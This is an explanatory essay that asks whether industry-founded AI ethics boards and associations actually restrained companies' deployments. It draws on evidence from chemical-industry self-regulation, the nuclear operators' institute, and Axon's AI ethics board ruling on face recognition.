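# Industry-founded AI ethics bodies: have they restrained their members?

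## What these bodies are and how to tell whether they restrained anyone

Since the mid-2010s, companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have set up boards, committees and associations to write norms for how they use it, and sometimes to rule on particular products. An industry-founded body is any such group that one or more companies created for their own use of AI. Its members are the companies its norms cover, so a company that creates a board for itself alone is that board's only member.

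According to Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), large technology companies admit that around 2016 they were releasing chatbots and photo-tagging services with few ethical safeguards and dealing with misuse or bias in later updates. As political and public scrutiny grew, Microsoft, Google and IBM created committees to review new services before release. Wagner, a critic quoted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), complained that much of the ethics debate was about "private companies avoiding regulation", and warned of ethics washing, which means appearing to have ethical oversight in order to improve a reputation or avoid legislation without changing conduct.

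The companies and their critics both make claims about conduct, so the test is whether a body restrained its members. A body restrains a member when it causes the member to drop, delay or change a deployment that would otherwise have gone ahead. A deployment is the release, sale or use of a particular AI system.

### The kinds of body

An outside advisory board is made up of people who do not work for the company, and the company can reject their recommendations. Google's eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council was a board of this kind.

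An internal review committee is a group of employees who examine proposed products or contracts. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team, a long-running example, reviews projects whose foreseeable use or misuse could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or undermine human rights. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the team has processed over 1,900 submissions since 2019, more than 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026.

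*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes a trade-off in choosing between insiders and outsiders. Insiders get information more easily and understand how the company works, but management can disband their committee at will, and they have little protection if they argue for something unwelcome. Outsiders are more independent but learn less, or learn it later.

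A body has binding power if a charter, contract or law gives it the right to make decisions that the company must follow. Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with this power, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds a trust and appoints its trustees, the trust funds a separate company, and that company contracts with the board's members. If a company defies a board whose authority rests on a contract, the worst legal consequence is liability for breaking the contract. The Oversight Board's binding decisions also concern posts, not whether an AI system goes on sale.

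A multi-company association has several firms as members, often rivals. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded one such association, the Partnership on AI, in 2016. It has since published guidance on topics such as labelling manipulated media.

A national association committee belongs to a country's professional or trade association. The Cyber Security Association of China has one for AI security, initiated by Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and other large companies. It began with 58 organisations, including universities and research institutes (Gao, *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee*). Such committees may address the government as much as their own members. For instance, the ethics committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence planned to submit its draft guidelines to policy-makers (Xinhua, *AI association to draft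 ethics guidelines*, 2019). Some of these associations are learned societies of researchers, so "industry-founded" describes them only loosely.

A self-regulatory organisation makes and enforces rules for an industry's firms, often under a government agency. The standard American example is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. FINRA writes rules for brokerage firms and examines the firms. It can also impose real sanctions, meaning penalties for members that break a body's norms. FINRA's *Key Statistics* for 2024 list 730 new disciplinary actions, $75.6 million in fines and surrendered gains, and four expelled firms. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly modelled a planned safety body on FINRA (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

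Federal law makes FINRA responsible for supervising its member firms. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a body without such legal backing can bind the companies that join, but not a provider that stays out or someone who modifies a model that its developer has published for anyone to download.

Formal power is a poor guide to what a body achieves. Schuett and colleagues point out that an advisory board can publish its advice, its members can resign in public, and employees can threaten to leave if the company ignores the board. So a board might stop a product without any legal authority, or have binding authority and never receive a case that matters. This is a reason to judge these bodies by what their members did, and to treat the charter as one possible explanation.

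### Foundings from 2014 to 2026

- 2014: The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence established its Ethics Committee, whose chair, Matsuo (2017), later described its work. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind the same year, as MIT Technology Review's *Inside the fight to reclaim AI from Big Tech's control* (2021) notes. An ethics board for DeepMind followed the purchase, though CMS's *What is an AI ethics board*, which relies on Wikipedia for this, gives no year for it.
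- 2016: A separate panel for DeepMind's health business met for the first time in June. Five companies founded the Partnership on AI.
- 2017: Microsoft created its ethics committee, by Reuters' dating.
- 2018: Google and IBM followed, again by Reuters' dating, although IBM (2024) puts the start of its own board in 2019. The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence appointed the roboticist Chen Xiaoping to set up its ethics committee, according to Xinhua's *China addresses building ethical AI* (2019).
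- 2019: Google announced its outside council in March. Fujitsu established a committee of external experts.
- 2022: Axon, which makes Tasers, announced an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council after most of its earlier AI ethics board had resigned.
- 2023: The Chinese cybersecurity committee began work in October. In December IBM and Meta co-founded the AI Alliance, an association that promotes open AI development.
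- 2026: OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

### Four questions

Whether a body restrained a member comes down to four questions about a single deployment.

1. Did the body take a position on it? The position has to concern an identifiable product, feature or contract. A view on facial recognition in general is not enough.
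2. Did the member change it? Cancelling, postponing and adding conditions all count. Promising to reflect does not.
3. Would law, press, customers or cost have produced the change anyway?
4. How long did the change last?

Take an invented company, Halden, which plans to sell software that ranks job applicants by their facial expressions on video. In March its ethics board advises against the sale. What Halden does next could go several ways:

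| What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Halden cancels the product. No law forbids it, customers had placed orders and two rivals sell something similar. Five years later Halden still does not sell it. | Lasting restraint |
| Halden cancels in the same circumstances, then puts the product on sale eighteen months later under a new chief executive. | Temporary restraint |
| Halden cancels, but a ban on such software was due to take effect in June and its largest customer had already pulled out. | Change with another cause |
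| Halden sells the product on schedule. | No restraint |

The last verdict also applies if the board never discussed the product, even if it had good reasons not to. Any verdict of lasting restraint is provisional and needs a date, because Halden could reverse itself in the sixth year.

How long a restraint should last also depends on what the body asked for. If Halden's board had wanted only a delay until an independent test for bias, and Halden had waited for the test and passed it, the later sale would have been consistent with the board's advice and should not count as restraint that wore off.

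### The counterfactual problem

The question about other causes is by far the hardest to answer because it depends on what the company would have done without the body, which nobody observed.

A case at IBM shows how hard it is to tell whether an ethics board restrained its company. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt facial-recognition technology to detect fevers and face coverings. IBM's ethics board declined, reasoning that manual checks would be sufficient and would intrude less on privacy. Six months later, IBM announced that it was leaving the face-recognition business. The refusal may have been an early step in a withdrawal that the board helped bring about, or the company may already have been losing interest in the business, in which case the board turned away work that few executives would miss. Reuters' account is consistent with both explanations.

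The companies' own explanations make it harder to tell whether their ethics committees restrained them. They told Reuters that acting responsibly was in their financial interest. To the extent that this is true, they would have made some of the same refusals for commercial reasons without a committee. Firms may also hold back because they expect new laws. Bill Foster, a US congressman who had held hearings on algorithmic discrimination, suggested that firms might deliberately stay out of very sensitive areas until the rules were clear. A committee's refusal in such an area may reflect legal caution.

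It helps to check whether the body objected before or after the bad press began, and whether rivals without a comparable body went ahead. It also helps to know whether the company wanted the business. When a Google Cloud committee unanimously voted down a client's credit-scoring project in October 2020, the unit expected such scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold in it. Lack of commercial interest is therefore unlikely to explain the decision, though fear of discrimination claims might. If an abandoned product returns soon after a body closes or loses influence, the body was probably holding it back.

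None of this proves that a body restrained its members, because rivals also differ in their customers and in how much risk they accept, and a product may come back because the technology improved. Where the evidence cannot separate the body's influence from other pressures, the right conclusion is that the cause is unknown, since crediting the body by default would count coincidences as successes.

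### Why publishing principles is not restraint

Many of these bodies have produced principles, codes or guidelines. Publishing these does not count as taking a position, because a principle alone does not identify which product a member should stop. Schuett and colleagues call such principles "necessarily vague".

The Japanese society's committee was unusually open about this. When it issued ethical guidelines in 2017, Matsuo wrote that there was "no pressing plan" for a system to check whether submitted papers or particular research projects conformed to them. The aim was to start a conversation with the public, which may well have been worth doing, but a researcher could ignore the guidelines without consequence.

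Principles can lead to restraint when somebody applies them. Schuett and colleagues imagine a board ruling that the release of an easily misused model would breach Google's principle "be socially beneficial". If Google then held the model back, the ruling would count as evidence of restraint. Similarly, a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law obliges a company to make, becomes evidence of restraint when a signatory changes a deployment to keep it. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes a recent commitment, which the White House and leading AI companies released in October 2026.

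The four questions will miss some of the influence that principles have, because principles may shape what employees think of proposing, and a project that nobody proposes leaves no trace. Google's old motto "don't be evil", for example, reportedly influenced the company's culture. But dropping this rule would mean crediting every published code with an influence that no one can check.

### Distortions in the public record

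Even with a clear test, the cases available to judge are a skewed sample, because these bodies tend to fail in public. Google announced its outside council on 26 March 2019 and shut it down on 4 April. ITPro Today's *The Industry's Growing Artificial Intelligence Ethics Challenges* (2019) describes a week of scrutiny, petitions and resignations before the shutdown. The trade press and public radio both covered the episode, including KQED in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*.

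When a company refuses a project internally, the public may not find out, because the client goes elsewhere or the feature never ships, and the company has reasons to keep quiet about both. Reuters revealed Google's credit-scoring decision about eleven months after the vote, along with other vetoes at Google and IBM and limits that Microsoft had put on voice-mimicry software. There could be many more refusals like it. The same problem exists outside AI. FINRA warns that its count of formal disciplinary actions leaves out the many investigations that it settled informally or closed without action.

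This first distortion makes the bodies look weaker than they are, but a second makes them look stronger, because most of what is known about their successes comes from the companies. Reuters learned of those refusals from the companies' AI ethics chiefs, who had an incentive to present their committees as effective. Microsoft has also said that it declined to build and deploy certain AI applications, and Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* attributes that claim to the company. IBM itself wrote the five-year retrospective on its board.

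The two distortions work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to think they cancel out. They also rule out using the most obvious measure, the share of proposals that a committee rejects. Reuters' account describes refusals but doesn't give the number of projects that the same panels approved. Microsoft gives a total for its submissions, but it breaks down the latest year's cases by subject, such as agents or healthcare, not by outcome. A company's report of its own refusal is still evidence, and it deserves more weight when it names the product, date and reason, or when someone with nothing to gain confirms it.

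Associations have the same difficulty. Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership*, a timeline of the association's first ten years, lists achievements that the association chose itself. It also announces an annual report on whether responsible-AI work produces real-world results, on the grounds that the field needs "not just commitments, but evidence that they're being kept". That report will be based on actions that organisations choose to submit.

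## Theory, and statistical studies of self-regulation in other industries

Researchers have far better data on chemical plants than on AI companies. Since 1987, American plants that handle large amounts of listed toxic chemicals have had to report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, whether or not their owners belong to a trade association. Researchers can therefore compare members of a self-regulation programme with non-members without relying on what either group chooses to disclose.

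Most of this work concerns Responsible Care, a programme that the US chemical industry's trade association launched in 1989. Researchers used it to test a theory of why rivals would create a body to restrain themselves, and why that body might fail.

### Why companies found such bodies

A chemical company's reputation depends partly on its rivals. Lenox notes in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (2003) that after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the shares of other chemical companies fell too. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that favourable opinion of the US chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. In industry polls, only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

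Lenox calls this shared reputation a commons, like a pasture that every herder uses and nobody has enough reason to look after. A clean company could publish its own figures, but outsiders would struggle to interpret them without comparable figures from competitors, and activists might find more to criticise. Companies therefore try to raise the whole industry's standards. The largest tend to lead, because a bad industry reputation harms a firm the size of DuPont so much that paying for improvement can be worthwhile even if smaller firms contribute nothing.

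Companies also hope to avoid new laws by regulating themselves. The chemical association argued that self-regulation would cut pollution at a lower cost than government rules. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, counted only about seven environmental codes among the thousands of national trade associations in the United States. Most were in industries the public distrusted, such as chemicals, oil and forestry. Drug makers had no plans for a code, although their products also injure people. Nash argues that the industry had less need to repair its image because patients feel the benefits of medicine directly.

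Another reason is pooled expertise. The chemical association held thousands of meetings a year where members could discuss problems, and it ran workshops on environmental management. When a cleaner process also saves money, an association can spread it without compelling anyone to adopt it.

A board that a company creates for itself alone does not oversee the company's rivals, so improving their conduct cannot be the motive. The company probably wants outside advice and credibility, and it may still want to persuade legislators that it can manage without legislation.

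### Why they may fail

A company that stays out of an association can free ride, benefiting from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. A company can also join and then skip the costly work, which economists call moral hazard.

Poor performers have a particular reason to join. King and Lenox compare membership to insurance, because after an accident or a lawsuit a member can point to the industry code as evidence that it followed accepted practice. The dirtiest companies are most likely to need that defence. The defence works only while outsiders cannot see how each member performs, since anyone with good information would judge the company by its record instead.

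Such members are hard to punish because associations depend on members' fees, and a member that dislikes the pressure can quit. US antitrust law, which forbids competitors from colluding, also limits what an association can do. Lenox points out that fines would worry antitrust authorities and that members cannot legally join in boycotting a firm that refuses to join, which leaves expulsion as the main formal penalty.

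Other scholars think formal penalties matter less than this suggests. Chief executives may dislike being told in front of their peers that their company is lagging, and the chemical association considered such embarrassment its most effective tool. Managers may also come to accept a code's values, or learn better methods from other members. Responsible Care was a good test of the disagreement because it had meetings and codes but almost no penalties.

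### A worked example

Suppose a company belongs to an association whose norms forbid a certain AI system. Deploying the system would earn the company 100. If it deploys while a member, the association has a 0.3 probability of finding out. The company would then lose 50 from damage to its reputation and another 300 from being expelled. It could instead resign before deploying, at a total cost of 60. Not deploying the system would earn it nothing.

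The expected penalty for breaking the rule as a member is 0.3 × (50 + 300) = 105, which is more than the gain of 100. But the company can resign first, at a cost of 60, and keep 100 − 60 = 40, which is better than holding back. It holds back only if the gain is below both the expected penalty and the cost of leaving, so this association can restrain only deployments worth less than 60.

| Rules of the association | Net result of deploying as a member | Net result of resigning, then deploying | What the company does |
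|---|---|---|---|
| No expulsion, free to leave | 85 | 40 | Deploys and remains a member |
| Expulsion, free to leave | −5 | 40 | Resigns and deploys |
| Expulsion, membership compulsory | −5 | Not possible | Holds back |

Without expulsion, a 0.3 chance of a penalty of 50 gives an expected penalty of only 15, so the member ignores the rules and stays in the association. Adding expulsion drives that member out, but the system goes on the market either way.

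Compulsory membership removes the option of resigning, as federal law does for US brokerage firms that answer to FINRA. The limit rises from 60 to 105, which is just enough to stop the company from deploying. If the probability of detection fell from 0.3 to 0.28, the expected penalty would drop to 98 and the company would deploy. Compulsory membership therefore needs competent inspection. Inspection also achieves little when a company loses little by resigning. Doubling the probability of detection to 0.6 would raise the expected penalty to 210, but the company would still resign and lose 60 instead.

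An association without legal backing could try to make companies lose more by leaving. A company loses less here by resigning than by being expelled, because a quiet departure attracts less attention. If the association announced why members left, or if large customers bought only from members, the company might lose more than 100 by leaving and would hold back voluntarily.

A company with its own ethics board doesn't face expulsion, and it can dissolve the board where a member of an industry body would resign. Even if the board sees every product and is certain to detect violations, a company that would gain 100 by overruling it will do so if it would lose only 50 from the bad publicity.

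The example treats the gain as fixed, but a body can change it by persuading the company. If a board convinces executives that the system would bring lawsuits costing 50, the gain falls to 50. That is less than the cost of leaving, so the company holds back even though nobody has made a new threat.

### Ethics washing and the layer-of-defence reply

Critics of corporate AI ethics think most bodies resemble the first row of the table. Ben Green, introducing the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), argues that current tech ethics enables ethics washing, in which a company calls itself ethical while changing little. Green cites an analysis of 36 prominent documents on AI principles, two from 2014 and sixteen from 2018. In Green's view, such efforts are vague, have no means of enforcement, focus on individual engineers and product design, and end up serving the company's existing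 incentives.

Elettra Bietti, writing in the same issue, takes a position between ethics washing and what she calls "ethics-bashing", the opposite mistake of dismissing ethics because companies misuse it. Green similarly distinguishes ethics as a way of asking what is right from ethics as companies practise it. Someone can believe a corporate board is a publicity exercise and still think the questions on its agenda deserve answers.

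The accusation makes claims about both motive and effect, and evidence of the motive does little to establish the effect. Companies may found a body purely to avoid legislation, then find that legislators won't believe in it unless it changes the companies' conduct.

Schuett and colleagues argue that ethics boards can add a "layer of defense". They concede that other parts of a company could do everything a board does, and that most boards support or duplicate existing work. But they think duplication is worthwhile when a mistake could be catastrophic, because a second group may catch what the first missed.

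They also warn that other teams may rely on the board and assess risks less thoroughly. Suppose a company's safety team misses one serious flaw in ten, and a board catches half of those. Together they miss one in twenty. If the safety team relaxes because of the board and starts missing one flaw in four, the two together miss one in eight, which is worse than having no board. The layer-of-defence argument explains how a board could help, but it is not evidence that any board has.

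### Design choices

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices. They reason from examples and research on corporate governance, and do not measure whether any board reduced harm. They say the right choices depend heavily on the company. Their options are still relevant to the worked example, because most of them affect how much a board finds out, what consequences the company faces for defying it, or how easily the company can get rid of it.

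The first choice is what the board is responsible for. It could advise the company's directors on strategy, oversee the release of models and research, help to assess risks, review the company's risk management, interpret its ethics principles or receive reports from whistleblowers. Overseeing releases is the most directly connected to restraint, since the board would consider particular products. Receiving whistleblower reports could improve detection, because an engineer who finds a serious flaw, and whose manager threatens dismissal, could report it to the board. Schuett and colleagues call this role very promising but warn that it could easily make things worse.

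On legal structure, they note the trade-off between informed insiders and independent outsiders. They add that an external board could contract with several companies, which would spread its costs and build its expertise. They expect few companies to agree to an external board with real independence, because the companies would lose control.

Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee choose the board's first members and that the board choose later ones, so that the company cannot gradually change the board's direction through appointments. The company should not be able to remove members over the substance of their decisions. Senior people may find it easier to get information and be heard, which matters most on a board that can only advise. Celebrities may mainly bring publicity. None of the external boards they looked at seemed to require full-time work. Part-time members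 will struggle to examine a complicated system before its release, but the company may find few qualified people willing to do more.

Decision rules that look like formalities can determine what a board does. A very high voting threshold favours inaction because it makes any decision hard to adopt. A board that can meet only when the company asks it to cannot respond to an emergency. Schuett and colleagues think that binding decisions probably make a board more effective. They describe a compromise in which the company's directors could override the board, but only with as large a majority as the board had.

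The last choice is how to provide the board with money and information. A company that funds its board directly can use the money as leverage, so it is safer to fund the board through a trust, several years in advance. Information is harder to secure, because the company may withhold facts, supply them late or bury them in long documents. A board therefore needs its own contacts among employees, and it should compare what managers say with the findings of internal auditors and outside reviewers. A board with binding authority but poor information is likely to deter little, as is an industry association that sets large penalties but is very unlikely to detect violations.

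### Responsible Care and pollution

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, required every member to adopt Responsible Care. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies should organise but set no level of performance. King and Lenox observe that a company could satisfy the demand for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed themselves each year and submitted the results, signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had expelled no members for failing to comply.

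King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for more than a pound of methanol. They estimated what a plant of a given size in a given line of business would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

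Their results on who joined fit the insurance theory. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, as were companies in dirtier lines of business. Larger, better-known companies and those that concentrated on chemicals were also more likely to join, as the shared-reputation theory predicts.

They found no sign that membership improved companies' conduct. In their simpler model, members improved relative to their sector more slowly than non-members did, by 0.045 units a year. This difference is small, since the typical spread in yearly improvement was about 0.4 units. It was no longer statistically significant when they compared each company only with itself over time, but few companies joined or left during the period, so that comparison relied on few cases. The data give good reason to doubt that Responsible Care sped up its members'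 progress and weaker reason to think that it slowed them down.

A comparison of the years before and after 1990 is harder to interpret. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. After Responsible Care began, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. If so, it reduced emissions mostly among non-members, and a comparison of members with non-members would miss that benefit. Alternatively, members may have reported their emissions more carefully at the start and so looked dirtier than they were.

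Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied a longer period, 1988 to 2001, and reached a harsher conclusion. Using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline.

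Their main concern was self-selection. If companies that find it hard to cut pollution are the ones that join, the programme will look bad even if it helps. They looked for influences that would push a company to join without directly affecting emissions at the plant being studied, and found them at the company's other plants. For example, political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow Chemical to join, but would not by itself make Dow's plant in Louisiana cleaner. The method fails if Dow applies what it learns in New Jersey to the Louisiana plant. The two economists ran statistical tests for this problem, but such tests cannot rule it out.

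The results depend heavily on the correction. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the work, used fewer plants and a different measure of pollution. Its uncorrected figures favour the programme. Between 1990 and 2000, members' plants reduced the toxicity of their air pollution, relative to plant size, by 11.8% a year, compared with 2.6% for other plants. After correction, most versions of the analysis showed no benefit from membership, and several showed a 7–9% increase in pollution. Two research teams using different methods did not find that the programme reduced its members' emissions. It is much less certain whether the programme increased them, and by how much.

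### Responsible Care and accidents

The same two economists found the opposite for safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which followed 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even at that lower figure, they estimated savings of $180 million a year.

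The two estimates differ widely, and another result makes the size of the effect more doubtful. The estimated reduction in process-safety accidents and accidents involving breaches of the programme's codes was 5.75 per 100 plants, although a narrower class of accidents would normally show a smaller fall than accidents as a whole. Still, all the estimates show a reduction, and they are the best evidence that an industry programme without real penalties changed what its members did.

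The incentive model may explain the difference between accidents and emissions. A serious accident is hard to hide and immediately costs the company money, and an accident had ruined the industry's reputation in the first place. Slightly higher emissions at one plant attract little notice. Members may have adopted the practices that protected them and neglected those that mainly protected other people.

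### Adding outside certification

The chemical industry responded to the early criticism by saying that it had replaced the old codes with a modernised management system and introduced a mandatory security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, every Responsible Care member had to obtain certification from an independent third party.

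This change let researchers test inspection separately. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with other plants before and after the requirement, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* applied a similar comparison to accidents at 1,460 plants owned by 956 companies between 1995 and 2010, and the effect was again statistically insignificant.

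Certification may still have had some effect, particularly on accidents, which are so rare that the studies could have missed a modest improvement. The results also measure only what certification added to the existing programme. Even so, they count against the popular remedy of impartial evaluation. King, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, lists it as a mark of effective programmes, alongside outside pressure and a forum for changing the rules. He also cites a government report that said his research with Lenox had helped Responsible Care to "achieve its promise", but the later studies give little support to the idea that certification fulfilled that promise.

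One reason may be that inspectors checked for written plans rather than results. Nash reports that in the voluntary reviews before the 2005 requirement, reviewers checked, for instance, that a company had a plan for transport accidents, but not whether it worked. The company also decided who could read the report. If compulsory certification kept that emphasis, a plant could pass without reducing its emissions. The worked example suggests another reason, which is that being found out matters to a company only if it has unpleasant consequences.

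### Expulsion and who joins

The threat of expulsion seems to affect which companies join. In 2003 Lenox and Nash compared four trade-association programmes, using more than 4,000 US companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to Lenox, dirtier companies were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner companies were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting poor performers had a history of expelling members that failed to comply. Lenox is rightly tentative about attributing the difference to expulsion, because the four programmes differ in many other ways. The comparison also looked at which companies joined, so it doesn't show whether the threat of expulsion made any of them cleaner.

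Chemical distributors, who buy from manufacturers and resell, show how expulsion can work. According to Nash, their association ended three memberships in 1995 because the companies refused to have their policies reviewed. It ended nine more after voting in 1998 to require on-site audits. The manufacturers' association said it had expelled nobody, though some members reportedly resigned when it pressed them to improve, an example of the exit problem.

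The distributors' association was stricter because its members' suppliers demanded it. Responsible Care obliged manufacturers to check how distributors handled their chemicals, and distributors were tired of a different audit for each supplier. A distributor that refused to comply risked losing its supply as well as its membership. Nash suggests that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners. Even this association refused to name the companies it had expelled, which must have weakened the penalty.

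### The nuclear operators' institute

The US Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the nuclear industry's own safety body, has a much better reputation than Responsible Care. In a detailed study, Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox use his account to explain why Responsible Care did worse.

INPO assesses its members' plants itself rather than relying on their self-assessments. It is also backed by a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice given the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission inspected the plant each time, and in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO had helped to stop an operating plant, but it did so by passing information to a regulator with the legal power to order the shutdown.

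A company that left INPO would gain little, because the commission would still regulate its plant. Members were also less tempted to cut corners. Rees noted that INPO covered fewer companies than Responsible Care and that government regulation limited economic competition among INPO's members.

The evidence for INPO's success is a case study, which cannot separate the institute's influence from the regulator's. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain that statistical studies are unlikely to do so either, because almost every company in a concentrated industry usually joins such a programme at the same time, which leaves no similar non-members to compare them with.

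### What carries over to AI

The argument about exit also applies to AI associations with little change. A developer that can resign with little consequence will not give up a valuable product because an association objects, however good its inspectors are. Antitrust law also applies to agreements among AI companies, so their associations face similar limits on fines and boycotts. A regulator behind the association, or customers who insist on membership, would make resigning less attractive, as the cases of INPO and the chemical distributors illustrate.

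Reputation works differently in AI than in the chemical industry. Chemical companies mostly sell to other manufacturers, and the public could hardly tell them apart, whereas the leading AI companies sell directly to millions of people under famous names. Lenox's argument implies that a company has more reason to behave well on its own, and less need of an association to make it do so, when outsiders can distinguish it from its competitors. That holds only if outsiders can judge a company's safety and not just recognise its brand, which is doubtful when AI companies test their systems internally. AI companies can still suffer for one another's mistakes if an accident leads to a law that covers all of them.

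There are few frontier developers, so they look more like nuclear operators than like the 1,500 companies in King and Lenox's sample. A small group is easier to monitor, and each member has a larger stake in the result. But AI developers face intense competition, which the nuclear operators did not. In the worked example, competition raises the gain from deploying, so a penalty that would have restrained an electricity company may not restrain an AI developer.

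The effect sizes do not transfer to AI, because a plant can reduce its emissions a little each year, while restraint in AI is a decision about a particular deployment. AI also has nothing comparable to a public register of 246 chemicals, plant by plant. King and Lenox remarked that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Lenox suggests that governments can help by requiring disclosure, which allows outsiders to put pressure on individual companies directly. Compulsory reporting of AI incidents might do the same, and would give researchers something to measure. Researchers would still lack a comparison group if all the leading developers joined the same body at once.

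## Axon's AI ethics board, 2018 to 2026

There is no comparison group for AI companies' ethics bodies, so the evidence about them has to come from individual cases. The best documented case is that of Axon, an Arizona company that makes Taser electroshock weapons and is the dominant supplier of police body cameras in the United States. Its AI ethics board published its main recommendations, and most of the members later explained publicly why they were leaving. Outsiders can therefore compare much of what the board advised with what the company did.

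### Founding, membership and powers

Axon launched the board in April 2018, while it was considering adding face recognition to its cameras. According to NPR's *Body Camera Maker Weighs Adding Facial Recognition Technology* (2018), cameras were getting cheaper and competition was growing, so Axon was turning to software that police forces pay for by subscription. Real-time face recognition could make that software easier to sell.

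More than 40 groups wrote to the board in protest before its first meeting, according to *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology* (Segarra, 2018). They called real-time face recognition on body cameras categorically unethical, because misidentifying someone as a suspect could be fatal and no safeguard would reduce the risk enough. They also wanted the board to give a central place to people from heavily policed neighbourhoods. Axon had invited civil-liberties and racial-justice advocates to join, but most declined.

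The Axon AI Ethics Board had eleven members, all from outside the company, by the time of its *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). They included lawyers, technologists and people with experience in law enforcement. Axon picked the first members, who suggested later ones. It offered each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two full meetings. It also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a non-profit centre at New York University's law school, which drafted the board's agendas and reports. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, also sat on the board.

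The board was purely advisory, meant to guide the company and "not to formally approve particular products". Jeremy Gillula, a board member, said in MuckRock's *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data* that the board would not be able to affect policy directly.

The members had no authority, but Axon promised to let them discuss any new technology with substantial ethical risks while the company was still considering it, and to explain its algorithms and the data behind them. One member acted as an ombudsperson for employees with concerns. The members reported that Axon had never refused them information, although its presentations took up much of the first two meetings and they once heard about a product only shortly before they had to discuss it.

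Board members could also speak publicly, within limits. Their non-disclosure agreements covered products in development. They could discuss a product once Axon made it public, but had to keep the details confidential if Axon dropped it. A product that Axon abandoned on the board's advice would therefore normally stay secret. The members wrote that their deliberations appeared to have changed which products Axon developed, but outsiders have no way to check this.

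### The 2019 report on face recognition

Face recognition took up more of the board's time than any other subject. The board was mainly concerned with face matching, which compares a face with a database of known people. Axon was already working on a different technology that finds faces in a video so that software can blur them, and the board supported it because it made footage easier to release to the public.

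Members considered three uses of face matching that they thought relatively uncontroversial: identifying a driver who had forgotten her licence, finding a missing person whose family had registered them, and spotting someone on a local most-wanted list. All three turned out to be more complicated than they looked. Members could not tell how much good the first use would do, because they did not know how often officers had to take drivers to the station just to identify them. Asking for the driver's consent might not protect anyone, since people often feel unable to refuse a police officer. Most open warrants in the United States are for minor offences, so a system justified as a way to catch violent fugitives could mostly find people who posed little danger.

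The board concluded in June 2019 that face recognition was not reliable enough to be used ethically on body cameras. Vendors' advertised accuracy of 99% or more meant little for a moving camera in poor light. The software also made more mistakes with people of colour, women and young people. The board said it would reconsider only when the technology was far more accurate and performed equally well across races, genders and other groups. Even then, it wanted communities to decide through an open, democratic process whether to adopt the technology.

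The board asked Axon to commit to not developing face-matching products, either for cameras or for Evidence.com, the company's online storage service for police evidence. Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, responded the day the report came out. Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech* quotes his statement that, consistent with the board's recommendation, Axon would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time". The Policing Project announced in *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019) that Axon had agreed to keep the technology off its products.

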